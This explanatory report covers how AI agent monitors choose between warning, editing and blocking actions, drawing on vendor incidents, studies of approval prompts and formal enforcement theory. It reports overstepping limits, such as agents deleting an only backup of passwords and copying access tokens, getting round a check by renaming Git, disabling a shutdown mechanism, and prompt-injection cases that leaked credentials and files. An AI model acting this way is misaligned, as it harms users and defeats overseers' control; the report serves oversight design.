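# When an AI agent monitor should warn, edit or block an action

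## What an agent monitor does and the three responses open to it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent monitor is a separate program or model that checks each action the agent proposes. It lets most of them through. When it intervenes, it can warn, which adds advice but still allows the action to run. It can also edit the action so that a changed version runs, or block it so that nothing runs.

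Monitors of this kind spread quickly in 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated monitor would make those decisions by default for individual and team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Codex, a rival agent from OpenAI, has a similar automatic reviewer, which the company uses internally (OpenAI, 2026). The monitor's choice of response matters because an agent that is stopped too often is useless for long unattended jobs, but it can destroy things people need if the monitor lets too much through.

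### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how such an agent works. The user's request goes into a prompt, which is the text the model reads. The model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software around the model executes the call and appends the output to the prompt. The model reads the longer prompt and produces its next request or answer, and a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls this way. Because the model only produces text, nothing happens on the computer until the software executes the call. A monitor has most of its power between the model's request and that execution.

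Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who tells an agent to "clean up old branches", an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. In Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, a branch is a separate line of work. Developers keep some branches on their own machines and others in a remote repository that the whole team shares. The agent lists the remote branches, builds a search pattern that matches the old ones, and prepares to delete them all. The user may have meant only the old branches on their own laptop, but the command would delete colleagues' branches from the shared repository.

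A monitor can intervene before the agent reads a tool's output. Claude Code's monitor scans the output for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. *AgentTether* (2026), a system for keeping agents on course, responds to ordinary errors by appending a correction to the tool's output. In the branch case, the monitor could add a line to the list of remote branches to tell the agent that several belong to other people.

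A monitor can also step in after the agent proposes an action but before the action runs. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), for example, the monitor suspends the proposed call $t_k$ and computes the state it would produce, $s' = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$. It then applies a policy $\Pi(s')$ that returns either "allow" or "block". If the policy returns "allow", the call runs. Otherwise, the monitor discards the projected state and sends the agent feedback so that it can recover.

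After an action has run, a monitor can still review the record of it. When a security alert goes off, OpenAI runs a second AI system over Codex's logs to help its staff tell expected behaviour from benign mistakes and from activity that needs escalation. This is useful for learning, but it does not undo the action. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude Code says that a check that runs after a tool has finished can change what the agent sees, but the files written and requests sent have already taken effect. In the design in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), even a monitor that receives notice of an action in advance may have no control over it, because the software does not wait for a reply. Anthropic also points out in *How we contain Claude across products* that once planted text has steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, so a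 review of the log may miss the leak.

### Warn, edit and block

Two questions separate the responses: does the original action still run, and who decides what happens next?

| Response | Does the original action run? | Who decides what happens next? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | It can | The agent, or the person who receives the advice |
| Approval prompt | Only if a person allows it | That person |
| Edit | No, a changed version runs | The monitor |
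| Block with reasons | No | The agent, which may propose something else |
| Block and end the run | No | A person, if one is available |

To warn about the branch deletion, the monitor holds the command and returns it with a note that the request did not mention the shared repository and that three of these branches contain work that exists nowhere else. The agent may then drop the command, narrow it, or send it again unchanged, in which case it runs. The monitor has to hold the command so that the agent sees the note before the branches are deleted. In Claude Code, developers can attach small programs called hooks to each tool call, and a hook can add a note for the agent. But according to Anthropic's reference for hooks, that note arrives alongside the tool's result, after the command has run.

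An edit changes the command. The monitor could substitute a command that deletes branches only on the user's machine. It could also add Git's "dry run" option, which makes Git list what it would delete without deleting anything. In Claude Code, a hook can make an edit by supplying a new input that replaces the agent's entire input. Claude Code then either runs the new input or shows it to the user first.

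Under a block, the deletion does not run and the agent receives a refusal as the result of its call. Anthropic's reasons for blocking this deletion are that the request was vague, the action is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. If the agent is told these reasons, it might ask the user, or it might delete only the local branches. If it deletes only the local branches, the same command runs as under the edit, but the agent wrote it, so its later steps and final report start from an accurate account of what happened.

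Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) formalize two of these responses in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Let $x_t$ be the situation so far, $a_t$ the action the agent proposes, $\pi$ the agent's model and $r_t$ a prediction of what the action would lead to. Their advisory setting corresponds to a warning. The agent sees the prediction and chooses the final action, $a'_t = \pi(x_t, a_t, r_t)$, and nothing can veto its choice. Their constrained setting corresponds to a block with a chance to try again. A gate turns the prediction into a verdict, $b_t = G(r_t)$, and the action either runs or goes back to the agent for revision. The revised action must also pass the gate. Their settings do not include an edit, but it could be written as $a'_t = E(x_t, a_t, r_t)$, where the monitor's own function $E$ replaces $\pi$.

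The notation helps show that the three responses cannot simply be ranked from mild to severe. A block stops more than an edit does, but it leaves the next move to the agent, whereas an edit replaces the agent's judgement with the monitor's. A block with reasons is in some ways closer to a warning, because both send the agent a message and they differ only if the agent insists on the action.

Some systems fall between warning and blocking. *RATION* (2026), an access-control system for agents, blocks any call that violates an explicit rule and names the rule. When a call exceeds a softer limit on how much an agent does, the monitor holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then raises the limit by 50%. If the agent repeats the call, it goes through unless it exceeds the new limit too. By the two questions above, a hold that lets the repeated call through is a warning with a pause.

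An approval prompt pauses the action and asks a person to allow or refuse it. It warns someone who can block the action, so how well it protects depends on how carefully that person reads it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the longer plans the agent submits. The company sells the monitor that replaces the prompts, so it has an interest in the comparison. Most prompts also concern routine commands, and even a careful reader would approve most of them. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people approve prompts without reading them carefully.

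### How a sandbox differs

A monitor supervises what an agent does, while a sandbox limits what it can do by running it in an environment where some files, networks and passwords are out of reach. OpenAI's rules for Codex separate the two. The sandbox sets where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, and an approval policy sets when the agent must ask for approval, for example because a task needs something outside the sandbox. If the sandbox holds no password for the shared repository, the agent cannot delete the remote branches, even if a monitor approves the deletion. It also cannot upload finished work there, which users normally want it to do.

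Two incidents that Anthropic has described show why a developer might want both a monitor and a sandbox. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. A monitor that compares actions with the user's wishes would have found no mismatch, because the instruction came from the user. A sandbox with no route to that address would have stopped the leak.

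The other incident involved Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, whose sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product needs them. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox enforced its rule correctly, but the rule restricted only which servers the agent could reach, not which account received the files.

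### Why an agent takes a harmful action

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. An agent can make an honest mistake about what its action will affect. Someone can hijack it with instructions planted in a file or web page, an attack known as prompt injection. Finally, the agent may pursue a goal of its own, which researchers call misalignment. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

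Any of the four causes could produce exactly the same command to delete the branches. The agent may have stretched "old branches" to cover everyone's, or mistaken shared branches for the user's own. It may have followed an instruction in a repository file. Or it may have been removing a colleague's work to serve some aim that nobody gave it.

Overeagerness is the best documented of these. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) separates it from scheming and sabotage, in which a model pursues goals that diverge from the user's, and collects examples from the developers' own reports. One Anthropic model gave Git another name to get around a check that blocked Git commands. An OpenAI model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive.

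Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, treat this as a problem of authorisation rather than ability, since an agent can complete the task and still do damage that nobody sanctioned. They asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files, and three also deleted a backup containing the only copy of the live system's passwords. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired test scenarios, but in none when the prompt included a paragraph spelling out what the user had authorised. Users do not usually add such a paragraph to requests like "clean up old branches".

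It is harder to say how often this happens in ordinary use. *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in about one in five harmless tasks, but it used scenarios designed to bring it out. Lim and Neo instead continued real coding sessions and steered them towards a temptation, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file. Roughly seven in ten of these continuations received the lowest score for overeagerness.

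Telling the four causes apart is itself a research problem. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* states that "behavior underdetermines motivation", and *Model Incrimination* starts from the same difficulty, since confusion can lead to the same act as bad intent. In one case, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even after instructions to leave it alone. Investigators found that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared once the prompt stated that shutdown came first.

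Investigators reach such answers by reading the model's reasoning and rerunning the episode with altered wording, but a monitor has to decide while the call is on hold. Anthropic's monitor also doesn't see the agent's own explanations, which the company removes so that a persuasive one can't lead to a bad decision. Removing them probably makes the monitor's verdicts on the action sounder, but it leaves less evidence about the action's cause.

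The cause affects what will work. If the agent is confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until the user approves them should be enough, but an agent bent on subversion will look for a way around it. A warning has the same weakness because it depends on the agent's cooperation, which an overeager or mistaken agent may well give but a hijacked one may not. Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases.

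### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a harmless action that the monitor flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful action that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it misses, so the two rates have different denominators. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.5% will flag about 50 harmless actions, so about five in six of its alarms will be false even if it catches all ten harmful ones.

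Both definitions assume that someone can say which actions were harmful. In the branch example, blocking the deletion is a false positive if the user works alone and wanted the remote branches gone, but allowing it is a false negative if colleagues still needed them. The label depends on what the user meant and who else relied on the branches, and the monitor may have no record of either. People also struggle to label actions. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.453, where 1 would be full agreement, among human annotators who reviewed the conduct of computer-using agents. The annotators had particular trouble with open-ended judgements about harm. Because the labels are uncertain, published error rates for monitors are somewhat uncertain too.

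Regulators face much the same choice. An inspector who finds a fault can advise the firm, order a specific correction or shut the operation down. Researchers have studied for decades how each response affects a firm's later conduct, but comparable evidence about AI agents is only beginning to appear.

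## Warning the agent or the person in charge

A warning doesn't block an action, so it prevents harm only if whoever receives it changes course. It may go to the agent, in its prompt, or to a person, usually as an approval request that they can dismiss with one click.

Either recipient has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it and act on it. Because each step depends on the ones before it, the chance that the warning works is a product of conditional probabilities:

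$$P(\text{works}) = P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{understood} \mid \text{noticed}) \times P(\text{believed} \mid \text{understood}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{believed})$$

If a warning depends on four independent steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the warning works only about 41% of the time. Agents and people tend to fail in different ways.

| Step | How an agent fails | How a person fails |
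|---|---|---|
| Notice | It never asks for the advice, or the advice lies many steps back in a long prompt | They have learned to click without reading |
| Understand | It takes up a suggestion that cannot work in its situation | They see a command but not its effects |
| Believe | It trusts planted instructions over the warning | They trust the agent, because nearly every earlier request was harmless |
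| Act | It swaps the action for another that is no safer | They want the task finished and approve anyway |

### Advice compared with enforcement

Zhao and colleagues compared advice with enforcement directly, using four models as agents. A predictor, normally a second copy of the agent's model, forecast whether a proposed action would break a safety rule. One set of runs had no predictor. In the advisory runs, the agent could choose whether to consult the predictor. In the gated runs, the gate described earlier sent risky actions back for revision.

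The agents worked in two environments. HarnessAudit has office-style digital tasks with rules about which tools and records the agent may use and where information may go. Its safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls as the agent breaks those rules. Its completion score gives partial credit for unfinished work. IS-Bench has simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan, and its scores are percentages of runs. Each cell below gives the results with no prediction, with advice and with the gate, in that order.

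| Agent | Digital tasks: safety | Digital tasks: completion | Household: finished safely | Household: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 |
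| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 |

On the digital tasks, the gate raised the safety score of all four models, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points. Advice raised the score for two models and lowered it for two, but most of these changes are too small to be strong evidence. Qwen's score without any predictor was 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4 in three sets of runs, so a shift of two points can easily arise by chance. But Qwen scored lower with advice from each of three predictors, by 3.4, 5.9 and 4.8 points, which suggests that advice made this model less safe.

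The household results show no clear pattern. The gate raised Gemini's rate of safe success by 12.6 points and cut GLM's by 7.1. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor in this environment, yet its rate was 5.5 points lower in the advisory runs than in those without a predictor. That drop must come from chance or from the presence of an unused tool, so differences of this size are weak evidence about the advice.

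The gate often reduced how much of a task the agents completed. On the digital tasks, it lowered GLM's completion score by 8.4 points and Terra's by 4.7, though advice lowered Terra's by 6.5. The gate also used far more tokens, the small fragments of text that models process. A digital task took about 135,000 tokens without prediction, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with the gate. A household task took about 45,000, 46,000 and 141,000 respectively. Advice added almost no tokens to household tasks because the agents hardly ever asked for it.

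The advice did little partly because the agents often did not seek it and seldom became safer when they did. They consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of digital runs and in at most 16% of household runs. After a consultation on a digital task, the agent's next proposal differed from the original 88% to 95% of the time. However, the recorded rate at which unsafe actions became safe was only 0% to 20%, depending on the model. These rates have different denominators, so they cannot be multiplied together.

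In several runs the advice did harm by reassuring the agent. One agent had drafted a compliance report and consulted the predictor because filing it was irreversible. The predictor returned a risk of zero, the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. Predictors often underestimated risk. When Zhao and colleagues tested them separately on recorded runs, some had high overall accuracy but missed many of the risky steps, especially those further ahead.

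All this applies most directly to advice that the agent has to request. A monitor that holds the branch deletion and returns it with a note doesn't wait for the agent to ask. It also sends nothing when it detects no danger, so the agent gets no explicit all-clear. Unsolicited warnings might therefore work better than the advisory runs suggest.

### Whether the explanation matters

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the agents actually used the predictions. In the gated setting, they damaged the feedback that the agent received after a check. In four versions, the gate kept its original judgement of risk, but the explanation was missing, unrelated to the action, garbled or replaced with filler. A fifth version reversed the judgement, so the gate allowed actions it had judged risky and blocked those it had judged safe.

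With normal feedback, Qwen scored 85.1 for safety and 82.4 for completion on the digital tasks. When unrelated text replaced the explanation, safety rose to 88.6 and completion fell to 71.9. With the reversed gate, safety was 90.1 and completion was 13.7. A high safety score can mean only that the gate stopped the work, because an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule.

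The tests suggest that much of the gate's benefit came from the refusal. When the gate refuses an action, the agent has to try something else, whatever the explanation says. A useful explanation mainly helps the agent find a way to finish the task. A warning gives the explanation without the refusal, which may be why it achieved less. This inference is indirect, because the gate was in place throughout these tests. It also does not fit every model. Gemini's safety and completion scores both fell when the explanations were missing, unrelated or garbled.

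Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a sandboxed copy of the environment. This better information raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score slightly, but Qwen and GLM became no safer. An agent that receives a correct report on one action can still break a rule later in the task.

*EviACT* (2026), a system for repairing software, offers a cleaner comparison, but it measured whether repairs worked and did not test harmful actions. It ran the same checks on 300 coding tasks, either as advice or as conditions the agent had to meet before continuing. The agent solved 72.7% of the tasks with advice and 81.0% with enforcement. Enforcement increased the amount of finished work here, whereas the predictive gate mostly reduced it, probably because *EviACT*'s checks include facts, such as whether the code builds, while the gate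 relied on forecasts. The agent solved 42 tasks only under enforcement, but it also solved 11 only when it was free to ignore the checks.

### How often to warn an agent

Warnings are easy to send, so it is tempting to send many. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) describes a monitor called Governor that watches for unproductive patterns. It labels each of the agent's steps as exploring, executing, planning or verifying, and applies simple rules to the resulting sequence. After 14 exploratory steps in a row, for example, Governor adds a note to the prompt that the agent has made no progress and should devise a completely different strategy. The note takes 50 to 100 tokens, and the agent can ignore it.

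One of Governor's rules was meant to end any run that reached 12 steps, on the assumption that long runs fail. Deng disabled it after finding that 97.4% of runs longer than 15 steps succeeded, compared with 92.5% of all runs. Deng also raised the threshold for the warning against repeated exploration from eight steps to 12, because agents that explored for eight to 12 steps in a row succeeded about as often as the rest. One advantage of warnings is that the agent can carry on, so the monitor's owner finds out whether the warning was right. A monitor that cut off every run at 12 steps would have produced no record of how well longer runs turn out.

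It is less clear whether Governor's warnings helped. The success rate was 88.1% in the 101 runs before Deng introduced the system and 94.3% in the 246 runs after, while average token use fell by 44%. But there were only 12 failures before and 14 after, and the 6.2-point difference in success rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could explain it. Deng did not assign runs at random, and the kinds of task may have changed over the eight days of the study. The paper also gives an overall average run length of 8.7 steps, which conflicts with its averages of 22.2 and 14.0 for the two periods. And since the rules target wasted effort, the study provides little evidence about warnings against harmful actions.

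*AgentTether* provides better evidence on how long advice lasts. The system works out why an agent failed a customer-service task and puts guidance at the start of the next attempt. In 173 such attempts, 99% of agents were following the guidance immediately after receiving it. By the fifth tool call 71% had never departed from it, and by the thirteenth fewer than half. *AgentTether* attributes the decline to guidance slipping out of the agent's effective attention as the prompt grows. The numbers fit that explanation only loosely. The share can only fall, because a single lapse counts for the rest of the run, and the lapse rate dropped from roughly 6% to 8% per step at first to about 4% later, even as the prompt grew. Some tasks may make the guidance harder to follow from the outset.

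Whatever the cause, one warning at the start of a long task does not last, so *AgentTether* can also repeat its advice during the run. It limits the repetition in several ways:

- It leaves a gap between interventions and avoids sending the same correction again and again.
- It sends reminders about unfinished corrections only after at least five steps, and at most three times in a run.
- It needs less evidence to intervene before a destructive action than before one that only gathers information.
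- Once the agent has made all the expected corrections, it stops intervening.

On banking tasks, the hardest of the three kinds, these reminders raised the number of repaired failures from 39 to 49 out of 83. The agent succeeded on 13 tasks only with reminders and on three only without them. The monitor intervened an average of 11.3 times on the 13 tasks and 29.3 times on the three. In those three, it kept issuing warnings around an action that the task required, and the agent may have kept replanning instead of carrying it out. Three tasks are a very small sample, and an agent already in trouble will trigger more warnings, so the higher count may partly result from the agent's difficulties rather than cause them. On airline tasks, the reminders helped twice and hurt twice.

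### Warning about what the agent reads

Anthropic's Claude Code warns an agent about possible planted instructions in the material it reads, before the agent has proposed any action. The agent still receives the material, with a note to treat it as suspect and return to what the user asked for. Similarly, when an agent has delegated part of a task to a second agent and the monitor finds something wrong in the second agent's actions, the monitor still delivers the results, with a security warning in front of them.

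Withholding the material would be safer against a real attack, but it would also deprive the agent of content it may need, such as a web article about prompt injection that includes an example of one. Anthropic can accept the risk of only warning the agent because a separate monitor later examines the agent's actions. That monitor never receives the tool output, so the planted text cannot mislead it directly, and it can still block a harmful action if the agent ignores the warning.

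It is hard to tell how much the warning adds. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against its three newest models with both protections on. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with neither protection, so a warning could have made very little difference to the results.

### Approval prompts

The problem for people is that they see too many warnings, and nearly all concern something harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reviews research on browser warnings, which has found that repeated exposure reduces attention, an effect called habituation. According to *The Are-You-Sure Confirmation Step Your Users Learned to Click Through* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, a 2015 brain-imaging study found that the visual cortex responded far less to a security warning after the second exposure.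 The post argues that this is a sensible adaptation, because a prompt that looks the same for routine and dangerous actions doesn't help people tell them apart, so they learn to skip it.

Reading the prompt may not help much either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. In the 290 incident reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), users had turned prompts off in 80 incidents, and uninformative prompts contributed to another 31. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code that file contains. A hijacked agent may also mislead its user, a risk that *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls agent-mediated deception.

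This helps to explain why Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but approve nearly every permission prompt. Users see a plan before the work starts, it is written in ordinary language, and they are the best judges of whether it matches what they want. Many rejections are probably requests for a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how vigilant users are about safety. But it shows that people will read a request and refuse it when it contains something they can judge.

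Anthropic tested people's vigilance more directly with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers used a coding agent in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the command.

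Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Claude Code's automated monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six commands that the monitor allowed, so having a person review those it allowed would have raised the total from 937 to 943. Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

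Habituation within a session can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why more than four in five testers approved the command when they had seen few prompts. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the command, or not cared much about the outcome. The last is a serious possibility because the testers were not working on their own projects and had no files or colleagues to protect. Developers at their own jobs may well be more careful. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start.

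Anthropic ran the study and published it to justify making the monitor the default. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands and does not report how many harmless ones each side would have stopped. The section on blocking covers the monitor's error rates on real work. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. That advice makes sense only if someone who knows the system and has a stake in it reads more carefully than the testers did.

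Independent evidence suggests that many developers do not read approval prompts closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers and cannot show cause and effect, but they give little reason to expect that telling people about incidents will make them read prompts.

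Clearer prompts may help people stop more overreaching actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. People who had to approve each action stopped 59.6% of the overreaching ones, over four times the rate in Anthropic's study.

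The two results are not directly comparable. Overreach made up more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation, so participants had good reason to stay alert, whereas a developer may see hundreds of harmless prompts for each dangerous one. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as an unrequested phone call to the airport, which 88% of participants who saw every action approved. Showing fewer prompts did not help in Yan's study. When an AI model approved eight of the necessary actions by itself, participants saw ten prompts instead of 18 but stopped slightly less of the overreach, at 53.9%. Eighteen prompts are probably too few for people to become habituated, so the benefit of cutting the number may appear only in longer sessions.

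The benefit could be large in a long session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and argues that the safest policy sends a person only some of the risky-looking actions. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions, of which ten are harmful. If the monitor asks about only the 20 most suspicious, and these include eight of the harmful ones, a person who stops 17% of those eight will stop about 1.4. If the monitor asks about all 200 and the harmful actions are spread evenly, the person stops 17% of those in the first 50 prompts and 5% of the rest, or about 0.8 in total, despite reading ten times as many prompts. Both totals are very low, so asking less often cannot make up for an inattentive reader.

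### When a warning is enough

A warning makes most sense when the recipient has information that the monitor lacks. In the branch example, the monitor needs to find out whether anyone else works on the project, and the user knows. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted the agent to check with them when instructions were ambiguous, and only they can settle what they meant. The agent may also have information that the monitor lacks. For example, it may have good reason to read a fifteenth file, but Governor cannot detect that reason because it tracks only the pattern of steps. If the recipient has no more information than the monitor, as when a developer faces a one-line command whose effects are hidden in a script, asking them shifts the responsibility without adding much protection.

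Warnings also have to be rare enough to be taken seriously, which depends on the monitor's false positives as well as on how sparingly its designer uses warnings. A useful prompt about the branches would appear only for deletions like this one, and would state that three of them contain work that exists nowhere else. If the prompt just showed the Git command again, in the same box as the last 50 requests, the person would probably approve it out of habit.

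Finally, a warning is suitable only if the harm would be tolerable should the recipient ignore it. An agent that ignores Governor wastes some tokens, and one that ignores Anthropic's note about a suspicious web page still has to get its next action past another monitor. Deleting the branches may be tolerable if a colleague has a recent copy and can restore them in a few minutes. If the shared repository holds the only copy, one careless approval would destroy the work, so a monitor that can detect this should not let the deletion depend on a person's approval.

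## Editing the action before it runs

A warning leaves the decision to the agent or a person, whereas an edit lets the monitor correct the command. If the agent is about to delete three branches whose only copy is in the shared repository, the monitor can make Git back them up first, without interrupting anyone. Edits therefore suit long unattended jobs. But neither the user nor the agent chose the edited action, and this causes most of the problems with edits.

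### What a monitor can change

| Edit | What the monitor changes | In the branch example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the scope | How far the action reaches | Delete only the branches on the user's own machine |
| Remove sensitive data | Text that the action would send | Strip an access token from a message that tells the team about the clean-up |
| Substitute a safe action | The action as a whole | List what the command would delete, and delete nothing |
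| Insert a missing step | What runs before or after the action | Copy the branches to an archive, then delete them |
| Alter what the agent sees | A tool's output, before the agent reads it | Leave colleagues' branches out of the list |

Some of these edits need much more knowledge than others. To remove an access token from a message, the monitor only has to recognise the token, and the message usually means the same without it. To narrow the deletion to local branches, the monitor has to guess what the user meant. If the user wanted the shared branches gone and was relying on the local copies, the edited command deletes the copies the user meant to keep. Blocking can't do this kind of damage because it never runs a new command.

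Inserting a backup is usually safer, since the deletion still happens. But the user may be deleting a branch because someone saved a password in it, and the backup would keep a copy of the password. Hiding colleagues' branches from the agent may stop it from proposing to delete them, but the agent may then tell the user that no other old branches exist.

Developers can already build such edits with ordinary tools. Claude Code's hooks can replace an agent's input. The *Interventions* documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, describes a monitoring component that returns one of five decisions: proceed, deny, guide, confirm or transform. These correspond roughly to allowing, blocking, warning, prompting for approval and editing. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) presents AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that each specify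 a triggering event, conditions to check and a response to enforce.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting or editing

The theory of such monitors is older than language-model agents. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied a monitor that watches a program's actions and halts the program before it breaks a rule. He showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Let $\sigma$ be a sequence of actions and let $\hat P(\sigma)$ mean that the sequence obeys the rule. The rule is a safety property if, whenever a sequence breaks it, every longer sequence $\sigma'$ that starts the same way breaks it too:

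$$\neg \hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \neg \hat P(\sigma') \quad \text{for every } \sigma' \text{ that extends } \sigma$$

The rule "Never delete a shared branch without first backing it up" is a safety property, because no later action can undo a violation. "Whenever you delete a shared branch, tell the team afterwards" is not a safety property, because a run that violates it just after the deletion can still satisfy it by sending the message. A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce this second rule well. Halting before the deletion may stop a run that would have complied, and halting just afterwards prevents the agent from sending the message.

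Basin and colleagues (2012) point out that Schneider's result also requires the sequence of actions to be enough to determine whether the run complies. Agents' actions often don't meet this condition. For example, a monitor can't tell from a list of Git commands whether a colleague still needs a branch.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives the monitor more powers by treating it as a machine that receives the actions a program attempts and outputs the actions that run. Suppose the rule requires a backup before deleting anything shared, and the agent proposes to list the branches, delete them and report to the user.

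| Monitor | Its powers | What could run |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Halt the program | List |
| Suppression automaton | Halt, or drop single actions | List, report |
| Insertion automaton | Halt, or add actions | List, back up, delete, report |
| Edit automaton | Halt, drop and add actions | List, delete local branches only, report |

All four outputs obey the rule, but two of them may well include a false report. If the agent wrote its report assuming the shared branches are gone, dropping or replacing the deletion makes the report wrong. Blocking with reasons is closest to suppression, except that the agent also learns what happened.

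Ligatti and colleagues propose two tests for a monitor. Let $\sigma$ be the sequence the program proposes and $\sigma'$ the sequence that runs. Soundness requires that whatever runs obeys the rule. Transparency requires that a run which already obeys the rule keeps its meaning:

$$\text{Soundness: } \hat P(\sigma') \qquad\qquad \text{Transparency: } \hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \sigma' \cong \sigma$$

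The symbol $\cong$ means that two sequences have the same effect, even if they differ in detail. Suppose the agent makes its own backup and proposes "list, back up, delete, report". A monitor that adds a backup before each deletion would run "list, back up, back up, delete, report". The monitor is still transparent if the extra backup overwrites the first with an identical copy. A monitor that turns every deletion into a dry run is sound but not transparent, because it prevents the deletion even in a lawful run.

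Soundness alone is easy to achieve because, as Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can enforce any rule by ignoring the program and outputting nothing. Zhao and colleagues' reversed gate came close to this by stopping most of the work.

In principle, an edit automaton can also enforce the rule about telling the team, by holding the deletion back until the agent sends the message and then releasing both. But an agent normally waits for the result of one tool call before it writes the next, so it wouldn't send the message while the deletion was on hold. The monitor would have to invent a result or send the message itself, and if it sent the message, the team would get a second one if the agent later sent its own. For interactive programs such as agents, Ligatti and colleagues recommend a stricter standard, under which each action of a lawful run must go through before the monitor considers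 the next, which rules out holding the deletion back.

The two tests also don't determine what should replace an unlawful run. A monitor can pass both by halting before the deletion, skipping the deletion or adding a backup, but the user would care a great deal which it chose. And a monitor can add only steps it is able to carry out, so it can't make the backup without the archive's password.

### Tracking a rule and changing the next step

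To insert a missing step, a monitor has to keep track of what the rule still requires. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, do this with linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about events over time. Write $d$ for a shared deletion, $b$ for a backup, $\Box$ for "always" and $\mathcal{U}$ for "until". The backup rule becomes

$$\varphi = \Box \neg d \;\lor\; (\neg d \;\mathcal{U}\; b)$$

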